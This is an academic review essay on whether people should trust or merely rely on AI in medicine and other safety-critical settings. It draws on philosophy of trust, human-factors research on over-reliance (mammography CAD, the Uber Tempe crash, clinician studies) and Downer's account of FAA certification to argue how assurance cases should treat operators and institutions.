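Governments and technology companies often describe the public's doubts about medical AI as a lack of trust that they need to repair. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues that this approach is at best ineffective and may be dangerous. Asking patients for trust means asking them to leave companies free to honour or betray it. People also cannot trust on request, as Baier had pointed out about the words "Trust me!", which reassure only those who already trust the speaker.

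Kerasidou and colleagues' main example is care.data, an English project to reuse patients' primary care records for research and other purposes. In 2013 people objected to the growing role of commerce in health care, doubted that the companies involved were committed to the public good, and worried about privacy. The project was eventually withdrawn. Policymakers often cite it as a lesson in the consequences of losing public trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues think the more important lesson is that officials did not take the objections seriously. In the surveys they cite, people were largely positive about machine learning in medicine but concerned about profiteering and about who would regulate the companies.

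They do not expect codes of ethics to fill the gap, because most codes are voluntary and a promise to behave well reassures only people who already believe the company. They would start instead with reliance, secured by contracts, regulation and clear accountability, and overseen by independent authorities. A company would comply out of self-interest, partly to avoid penalties. Trust might follow if the company's conduct over time deserved it.

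Under this proposal, companies would behave well to avoid a penalty, as Potter's sexist employer does. It may be sensible for a patient to accept this, because she cannot inspect a company's motives, and a penalty gives the company a reason to act well whatever they are. But she then relies on the company and the regulator as well as the tool, and she needs evidence about each. She cannot learn from the tool's accuracy figures whether the regulator would act.

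*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of machine learning in the diagnosis of rare diseases, discusses a similar proposal by Graham, who would base dealings with companies on "confidence", meaning reliance with a guarantee. This would require openness that people can check, clear accountability, assurances that the data are representative and serve the public good, and sanctions for developers who fall short. Most of these conditions concern the conduct of organisations. The study objects that Graham never clearly separates confidence from ordinary reliance.

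### A separate kind of trust for machines

Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the Commission's expert group, dismissed the idea of trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues set out the argument behind the remark:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or keeps moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
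3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion means that it makes no sense to ask whether AI is trustworthy, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. It does not mean that AI is untrustworthy in the way a liar is. Zanotti and colleagues accept the second premise for present systems, but they say that the first describes trust between people and need not apply to trust in machines.

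They ask what the idea of trustworthy AI is for. The Commission's guidelines list seven requirements. Only one covers accuracy and robustness, and the others include human oversight, transparency and fairness. On their account, trust in a machine, like trust in a person, starts from reliability, also needs an ethical element, and offers some guarantee to people who are vulnerable and cannot be sure of the outcome.

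In tests, software that detects skin cancer has matched or beaten doctors, yet some systems perform significantly worse on dark skin. It is also virtually impossible to reconstruct how these systems reach a diagnosis, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong one.

The skin cancer example supports Zanotti and colleagues less than it seems to, because a tool that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and testing a reliability claim about those patients would expose the fault. Engineers could also include claims about transparency and human oversight in an assurance case and look for evidence of them. Zanotti and colleagues give good reasons for assurance to cover more than average accuracy, but they don't identify anything that couldn't be assessed with evidence.

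Their comparison with people also has an important weakness. They imagine climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber some guarantee beyond Jessie's past record. An algorithm has no such obligation, so any comparable guarantee for its users comes from the people who built limits into the system and keep checking that those limits work.

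### Trust as a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) draw on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's idea that trusting people means expecting them to keep a commitment. By their definition, a person trusts an AI model if she believes it can keep a particular contract and accepts that she will be worse off if it does not. The contract must be explicit, for example that the model labels scans correctly or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

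Trusting a model to be correct can mean trusting it only on certain kinds of cases. If a model is right only half the time but its errors follow a pattern, a user who learns which cases it handles well can safely depend on it for those. Knowing which cases those are is closer to what a radiologist needs than an overall score.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test for this, they propose measuring how much people trust a model, changing how well it works, and measuring their trust again. If their trust stays the same, it must have come from something else, such as a polished interface. Trust can therefore be unwarranted even when the model is excellent. An assurance case may show that the stroke tool works, but finding out whether the radiologist trusts it for that reason requires measurements of operators.

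Jacovi and colleagues say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, not a promise by the machine, which they say has no real intent. Trust that rests on the developer is trust between people, which their model leaves out. In practice they agree with Ryan that the machine has capabilities and people have obligations. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because users do attribute intentions to AI, but their definition only describes how users think and gives no reason to suppose that they are right about the machine. Ryan regards the habit of attributing intentions to AI as the mistake to correct.

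*Trust in AI* (2022) defines a "contractual trustworthiness score" as a user's subjective estimate, based on evidence about a model's behaviour, of the probability that the model will fulfil the contract. Trust in this sense is almost the same as an assurance engineer's confidence in a claim. The user then considers the risks and consequences and decides how closely people should supervise the model, on a ten-level scale from human oversight to full independence.

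### Trust as less checking

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree, rather than as reliance plus something extra, so anyone who relies on a system also trusts it to some extent. On his account, trust is greater when users spend less time and effort monitoring the system, and when they expect to gain more from relying on it. That expected gain grows with their confidence that the system will succeed.

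His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob relies on it appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. But he also reads its documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues get equally good results with much less effort. Bob trusts the system less than they do, though he uses it just as well. Even if hospital rules forced everyone to do the same checks, trust could still grow as the doctors became more confident.

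On this account, evidence can justify trust but does not replace it. While Bob studies the interface, he is monitoring more, so his trust is lower. What he learns may later justify checking less, and his trust then rises for a good reason. Ferrario calls an AI system trustworthy if its capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust. An assurance case would then be a way to establish how much checking users can safely give up, which matters a great deal when they have little time, as when a radiologist has forty scans waiting.

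Ferrario can claim some support from Baier, who wrote in 2013 that trust involves reducing monitoring and supervision. But his definition also implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him deeply if they never looked at a clock, and Baier used that example to distinguish trust from mere reliance. Less checking may not indicate trust on a busy ward either, because a doctor may skip checks when she is tired or short of time. Ferrario admits that nobody has yet systematically tested his framework, and that it does not explain how people form the probabilities on which their confidence depends. It could still be useful to researchers, because checking is easier to measure than good will.

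### When a track record justifies belief

Even if users need only to rely on a system, they need some reason to believe its answer when nobody can follow the steps that produced it. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers one in a theory called computational reliabilism. The paper discusses computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person has the time or mental capacity to check. If justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation's result.

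They avoid this conclusion by adapting the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. One of his illustrations is an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely tomorrow, but a good cup that a bad machine produced by luck does not. The version for computers runs as follows:

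*If a person's belief in a result comes from a reliable computer simulation, the belief is justified.*

The user need not understand the computation, but somebody needs grounds for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model. Validation checks that the model represents the real world well enough for its intended use.
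- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they all give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures** with earlier implementations.
- **Expert knowledge**, which is weak on its own because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

They offer no way to measure how much each contributes. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medical AI and argue that an algorithm's reliability can give doctors reason to trust its results even when nobody can see how it works. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general, as an alternative to demands for transparency.

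Goldman's original theory requires only that the process be reliable, even if people cannot show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who depends on a verification method to have reasons for thinking that it works. Those reasons may depend on further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Airliner software shows why the stricter version suits engineers. By Goldman's standard, the record of software certified under DO-178C is enough to justify confidence in that software. But answering Rushby's worry about new kinds of software also requires explaining what made the process reliable and showing that the explanation still applies.

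Even the stricter theory only sets a standard for when to believe a result, and safety requires a standard for when to act on it. A process that is right most of the time can justify believing its next result and still be far too dangerous to control a car's brakes. Passengers could justifiably believe that their flight would land safely long before failures became as rare as regulators now require. An assurance case has to combine the probability of an error with the harm it would do, and computational reliabilism does not account for harm.

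In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen objects instead that existing accounts of opaque AI, including this one, fit poorly with the widely held view that scientific knowledge depends on networks of trust between people. Hospitals depend on trust in a similar way. Few doctors will validate the stroke tool themselves, so even if its record justifies believing its output, most must take someone's word for that record.

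### What performance evidence can settle

Even if Ryan is right that reliance is the only proper attitude to a machine, it does not follow that evidence of reliability is enough. That would follow only if people depended on nothing except the machine, and Ryan himself rejects that premise. A passenger in a driverless car also depends on the company to admit faults, test its updates and suspend the service when something goes wrong. Evidence about the car's driving can justify relying on this version of it in its operating domain, but does not establish how the company will act in the future.

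Kerasidou and colleagues would extend reliance to the company by giving it strong reasons to behave well. People could then check more of what they rely on, including laws, inspections and past penalties. But motives still matter because they help to predict conduct in conditions that nobody has yet observed. The staff of Potter's employer care about his motives partly because he might start treating them badly if the authorities stopped enforcing the law, and nothing in his good record would have warned them.

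Engineers face a version of this problem with machines that have no motives, such as a pedestrian detector that passes a test only because it has memorised the streets. They can deal with it by designing better tests and finding out why the system succeeds. So to the extent that good will matters because it helps predict future behaviour, other kinds of evidence can largely replace it.

But on the normative account, trust involves more than prediction. Suppose the stroke tool misses 5% of strokes, exactly as its assurance case says, and a patient whose stroke it misses is left disabled. If she was merely relying on the tool, she has been unlucky. She may still believe that someone owes her an explanation of why a 5% miss rate was acceptable and why no radiologist caught the error in time. If trust includes a commitment to answer for the outcome, the accuracy figures did not address what she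 was trusting the hospital to do.

None of this depends on whether the tool itself deserves to be called trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues could say that it does and Ryan that it cannot, but both would still expect people to give the explanation. The hospital's safety case could name the person responsible, describe how the hospital handles complaints, and even include evidence that staff have followed the procedure, but the patient would still need that person to meet her and answer honestly.

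## The view that operators' trust must itself be designed

People who work with machines form attitudes towards them that affect what they do, whether or not philosophers would call those attitudes trust. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, therefore treat an operator's trust as something to measure and shape. They argue that a reliable system can still be unsafe if its operator trusts it too much or too little. If they are right, an assurance case cannot replace the operator's trust, because the system's safety depends partly on that trust being well placed.

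John Lee and Katrina See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator's beliefs about a machine shape her trust, her trust shapes what she intends to do, and she then does it if circumstances allow. She may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a designer may change an operator's trust without changing her behaviour.

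### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997). They define "use" as operators choosing to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, so that operators stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Lee and See give an example of misuse in the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned.

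"Disuse" is neglecting automation that would help, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley say the usual cause is false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will sound about eleven times in 1,000 checks, and ten of those alarms will be false. Operators will learn from experience that the alarm is nearly always wrong when it sounds, even though a test report could truthfully list its accuracy as 99%.

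The remaining term, "abuse", applies to designers and managers who automate whatever they can without considering the effect on human performance, and leave the rest to the operator. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so when investigators find that an operator failed to pay attention, they also need to ask who gave her a job in which people seldom stay attentive.

### Why being right on average is not enough

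Trust that matches a machine's average performance is well calibrated overall, but it can still have poor resolution or specificity, two other properties that Lee and See describe. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it is poor if the operator's trust hardly changes when the machine's performance varies widely. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine (functional specificity) or its performance at a particular moment (temporal specificity).

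Take a detector that is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in fog, with fog one tenth of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80%, or 96.2%. An operator who assumes 96% in all weather is almost perfectly calibrated on average. Over 1,000 decisions, her expectations compare with the facts as follows:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
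| Errors she expects | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Errors the detector makes | 18 | 20 | 38 |

The operator is slightly too suspicious in clear weather, and in fog she expects only a fifth as many errors as occur. If she has time to double-check 100 decisions, she will examine about four errors by spreading her checks evenly, or 20 by saving them all for fog. An assurance case that reported only the overall error rate would be accurate but wouldn't help her decide which decisions to check.

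To adjust her trust this way, the operator needs information, which Lee and See sort into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does, including its record. *Process* is how it works, and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. For the hospital's stroke tool, performance would include how many strokes it caught last month. A radiologist who knows the process might realize that a patient's metal implant could cause an error. If she knows that the tool's purpose is to set the order in which she reads scans, she should not take the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

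In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, which Baier thought essential. For Lee and See, the machine itself need not be benevolent, because the intentions can be the designer's, provided someone tells the operator what they were. They also report that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile.

### Evidence from earlier machines

People can trust a machine because of what they think it is for, even when they have just seen it perform badly. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room, then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the emergency, although half had watched it guide them badly minutes before. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was labelled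 "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and on its bad runs it had gone into the wrong room and driven in circles. During the emergency it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which the volunteers had entered.

According to the university, there were 42 volunteers in total, most of them students. In later variations, some of them followed the robot after a researcher had said it was broken, and a few followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Most participants across the experiments explained that the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*. Some may also have guessed that a university would not endanger them, which would make following the robot less reckless than it looks. In earlier computer simulations, by contrast, people stopped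 trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Designers who test only in simulation could therefore wrongly conclude that operators will notice a faulty machine.

#### Computer-aided mammography

Before current AI, American radiologists used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Reader studies were encouraging. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed. They identified cancer in 42% of their readings of the missed cancers with the software, compared with 32% without it, but they also recalled more healthy women. After Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for the software in 2002, use of the software grew to cover 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2008.

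Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read in ordinary practice. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this comparison because it covers a subgroup. The whole study was also observational, so the two sets of women may have differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for.

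Base rates help explain the gap between the reader study and the clinic. About a quarter of the cases in the 2003 set were cancers, compared with four or five per 1,000 in screening. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even on the most optimistic view, the software would help to find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while adding between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks. Radiologists have to dismiss nearly every mark they see, which encourages disuse. They may also misuse the software. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report some visible abnormalities when the software had not marked them.

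#### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently,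 because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard for a collision it could no longer prevent.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking down, and in the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and stop the car.

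The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. Five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because that system's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided hitting her in 17.

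The operator's distraction is hard to explain as one employee's misconduct, because she had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and received an award for her performance. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning inadequate monitoring of a machine that seldom fails, and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Nobody measured her trust, so she may simply have been bored. Either way, Uber's safety depended on her behaviour and the company did not check it, so in Parasuraman and Riley's terms, Uber's abuse of automation led to her misuse of it.

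### What studies of current systems show

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that automation can induce. People make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook something the machine has not flagged. The Tempe operator made an error of omission. Most recent experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to provoke in a laboratory.

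*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a widely cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%, and the share for inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. No real AI system produced the suggestions, so the result shows how people respond to the label "AI" and a short run of correct answers.

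Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a real model in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with citations to medical literature and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

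The citations had a large effect on who was misled. When a physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. It was reasonable to consider the citations, since the assistant was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of raters found support and on 66% of the others. This cue gave the physicians' trust better resolution, but it misled them in the minority of cases where a wrong answer looked well supported. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely both to approve its sources and to switch to it.

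The assistant ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model by current standards. A better model would give wrong advice less often, but doctors would also be less prepared for wrong advice when they received it, if the research on rare failures applies to them.

Some evidence points to the opposite problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have ignored or failed to draw out much of what it could offer. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

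If doctors working with an AI are only as accurate as the AI alone, they introduce as many errors as they correct. A safety case that counts doctors as a safeguard would therefore need evidence that their interventions do more good than harm. Doctors could still improve safety without improving average accuracy, because the errors they correct may be more dangerous than the ones they introduce.

Over-reliance also seems to be milder in some real clinics. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from physicians' notes which physicians had worked with the chatbot. It did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the result would be the same if they had paid the chatbot little attention, and it does not directly measure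 what they would do with a wrong assessment.

#### Loss of skill

An operator who is supposed to catch a machine's errors needs to keep the skill to do so. The best-known warning that this skill can fade comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which the share of unaided examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had been exposed to AI.

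A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of them did few examinations in the final phase, and one did only 14. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with the software improved trainees' later work, but the study included only six doctors.

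The studies included so few doctors that it seems premature to say whether AI erodes skill in general. A hospital that depends on its doctors' unaided skill could find out whether this is happening to its own staff by occasionally switching off the software and measuring their detection rates.

### Which design measures changed behaviour

A designer who wants operators to trust the detector appropriately might start by displaying its uncertainty. If the screen showed 80% in fog and 98% in clear weather, the operator could check its output only in fog. None of the experiments above tested this kind of display on its own. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest test, a trial with 101 American radiologists. One group saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, ranked, which at least shows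 that the model produced alternatives, but the list did not make them more careful. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a single diagnosis.

A display also depends on a usable measure of the machine's uncertainty. In Tempe, the software's label for the pedestrian kept changing, which was a sign that something was wrong, and the car gave the operator no indication of this. But a warning at every change might have sounded so often that operators learned to ignore it.

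Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. In an analysis limited to cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this limit also excluded the cases in which help mattered most. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

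Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) offers a plausible account of these differences. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. Effort also mattered in an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. Making suggestions as easy to correct as to accept is an inexpensive change, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for most explanations.

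The case for *training* is weaker than its popularity suggests. Uber's course prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and the volunteers in the smoke had just seen the robot's faults for themselves. Selecting suspicious people may not work either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. For language models, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they also get training in AI. Such training may well help people use good advice, but noticing bad advice after months of good advice is a different skill.

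*Forced checks* have done better in tests. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, but does not eliminate it. Every physician in Chanda and colleagues' study had committed to an answer first, and many still gave up correct ones. The method also suits some jobs badly. A radiologist cannot judge a scan before learning whether the stroke tool flagged it, because flagged scans appear at the top of her queue. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the car and reports to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB welcomed these changes but gives no figures for how much operators' attention improved.

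*Limits on use* depend least on psychology. If the owner of the foggy detector forbids its use in fog, its error rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, and the operator's constant 96% trust becomes only slightly too low. Somebody or something still has to recognise fog. Limits can also apply to the operator, as in Uber's later rule that nobody should sit in the driver's seat for more than four hours per shift. The most drastic option is to remove the operator, as Waymo has done. This ends the problem of an inattentive driver but also removes the chance for an attentive one to catch errors. Tate points out that safety would still depend on how other drivers expect the car to behave.

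### Operator behaviour in an assurance case

An assurance case has to support all three of Tate's conditions, including the third, correct use by the people involved, and he lists human-factors evaluations among the evidence. He also gives a useful test for explanations, which is whether they improve appropriate reliance or someone's confidence in a claim. He warns that developers generally cannot repair a bad division of labour afterwards with training or a new screen, because the machine's side of the interaction is part of its hardware and software.

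If Uber had written out its safety argument at Tempe, one step would have been something like "if the car fails to respond to a hazard, the operator will prevent the crash." That step needs at least two subclaims, that an attentive operator has enough time to act and that the operator will be attentive. The NTSB's measurements broadly support the first subclaim for this crash. Uber's own recordings contained evidence against the second. A reviewer who raised the defeater *operators may stop watching the road* could have had someone check those recordings.

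For the stroke tool, the claim can be quantified. Suppose the tool flags 95 of every 100 strokes, and the hospital wants the tool and the radiologist together to miss no more than one in 100. The radiologist must then find at least four of the five strokes the tool misses. If she starts skimming unflagged scans and finds only one of the five, four strokes in 100 go unnoticed, even though the tool is as reliable as before. The case therefore needs a subclaim such as "radiologists on the night shift find at least 80% of the strokes that the tool does not flag".

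Evidence for such a claim has to come from cases where the tool is wrong, and a good tool is rarely wrong. If one scan in 20 shows a stroke, the tool will miss a stroke in one of every 400 scans. At 40 scans a night, that is one miss every ten nights, so collecting 100 would take nearly three years. The hospital could collect them faster by slipping in old scans with strokes that the tool is known to miss. But frequent failures keep people alert, so the more of these scans it adds, the better the radiologists will probably perform compared with an ordinary night. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study received wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases, so their results are a poor guide to how people behave when the advice is wrong once in 400.

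Combining methods is probably safest. An experiment with many planted errors can compare two screen designs quickly. Planting fewer scans over several months, without warning on the day, gives a more accurate estimate of performance on the ward. Time pressure must also be realistic, since studies disagree about its effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and another in which it reduced it. To measure errors of commission, researchers can count how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. When the tool misses something, it gives no advice to accept or reject, so measuring errors of omission requires a comparison with similar scans that radiologists read without the tool.

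The claim also holds only for a limited time, because staff change, skills may fade, and the manufacturer will update the software. An update that raises the tool's detection rate from 95% to 99% would make its failures five times rarer. The radiologists might then watch for them less closely, so the hospital would have to measure their performance again even though the tool had improved.

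## The view that assurance depends on trusting people and institutions

Someone at the hospital has to plant the old scans, count how many strokes the radiologists find, and report the result honestly. The patient will never meet that person and could not check the figures if she did. Sociologists and theorists of institutions argue that nearly everyone who depends on a safety-critical system is in the same position, because they cannot check its assurance case and have to trust the people who wrote, reviewed and accepted it. On this view, assurance moves trust from the machine to a series of people.

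### The regress

Suppose the patient's son asks why he should believe that the stroke tool is safe. Each answer gives him something else to ask about:

1. The hospital claims that the tool finds 95% of strokes in its scans.
2. He asks for the evidence, and the hospital shows him the report of a trial on 2,000 scans. He cannot rerun the trial, so he has to believe the report.
3. He asks who checked it. An outside assessor confirmed that the scans were typical of the hospital's patients and that nobody had removed the difficult ones.
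4. He asks why he should believe the assessor. She holds a professional accreditation and has declared that she has no financial interest in the manufacturer.
5. He asks who awards the accreditation and checks the declarations. A professional body does, and a government department supervises that body.

He can keep asking, but eventually he will run out of time, expertise or access and have to take someone's word. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued more generally that measures to stop people from betraying trust must themselves rest on trust, so there is no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians.

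The son could check any one of these answers if he were determined enough. He could look into the assessor's past work, or pay a statistician to reanalyse the trial. But he could not check them all, and he would have to trust that the statistician was competent. The regress therefore leaves each claim open to checking, but it means that nobody, including the experts, has confidence in a whole assurance case based only on what they have checked themselves.

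### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Even a regulator with technical staff and legal powers may have to rely on its judgment of people. The sociologist John Downer studied the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the most respected regulators, which has to certify every new type of airliner. In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), he concluded that the FAA mostly assesses the people who build aircraft, because it cannot adequately assess the aircraft. He published the argument as an article, *Trust and technology*, the following year.

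One of his examples is a test in which engineers run a jet engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds must hit the engine where it is most vulnerable, but engineers have to work out where that is, and it can change with the bird's weight and speed. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots. Critics objected that airliners may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the blades, but the Air Line Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this. Judging such a dispute well takes close familiarity with the engine, and most people who have it work for the manufacturer.

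The FAA therefore deputises some of the manufacturers' engineers to check designs and oversee tests on its behalf. In 1980 it had about three of these designees for each member of its certification staff, and by 1992 it had eleven. In 1993, Congress's auditors estimated that the FAA delegated 90 to 95% of its regulatory activity. An internal review in 1989 had found that the FAA delegated practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff did not know the system well enough to say how to test it.

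The FAA can get to know the engineers. Through constant contact and a good deal of gossip, its staff learn who is careful, who is honest and who cares most about promotion. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and finds it in other industries too. He quotes a 1996 interview in which a regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence said that a single organisation could have some groups fit for safety-critical work and others "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine". Rushby had conceded something similar in 1993. He wrote that engineers look at "how hard we tried" because they cannot measure how well they have done at the highest levels of reliability.

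Official reviews of the designee system have largely dismissed worries about conflicts of interest, on the grounds that crashes are ruinous for manufacturers. The history of the DC-10 supports this argument. After a string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers also depend on selling new designs to survive, and an engineer who helped to build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. It would also be hard to explain why the FAA is needed if self-interest were enough to keep aircraft safe.

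He would keep second-order regulation, since he sees no better alternative, but he objects to the FAA presenting its work as an objective examination of machines. Members of the public can discuss whether Boeing's interests match their own, even though few can discuss the stresses on a fan blade.

### Can proof end the regress?

An engineer might object that bird tests are unusually messy, and that mathematical proof needs no trust because anyone can follow it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the claim about proof in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of attempts to prove by computer that programs and chips are correct.

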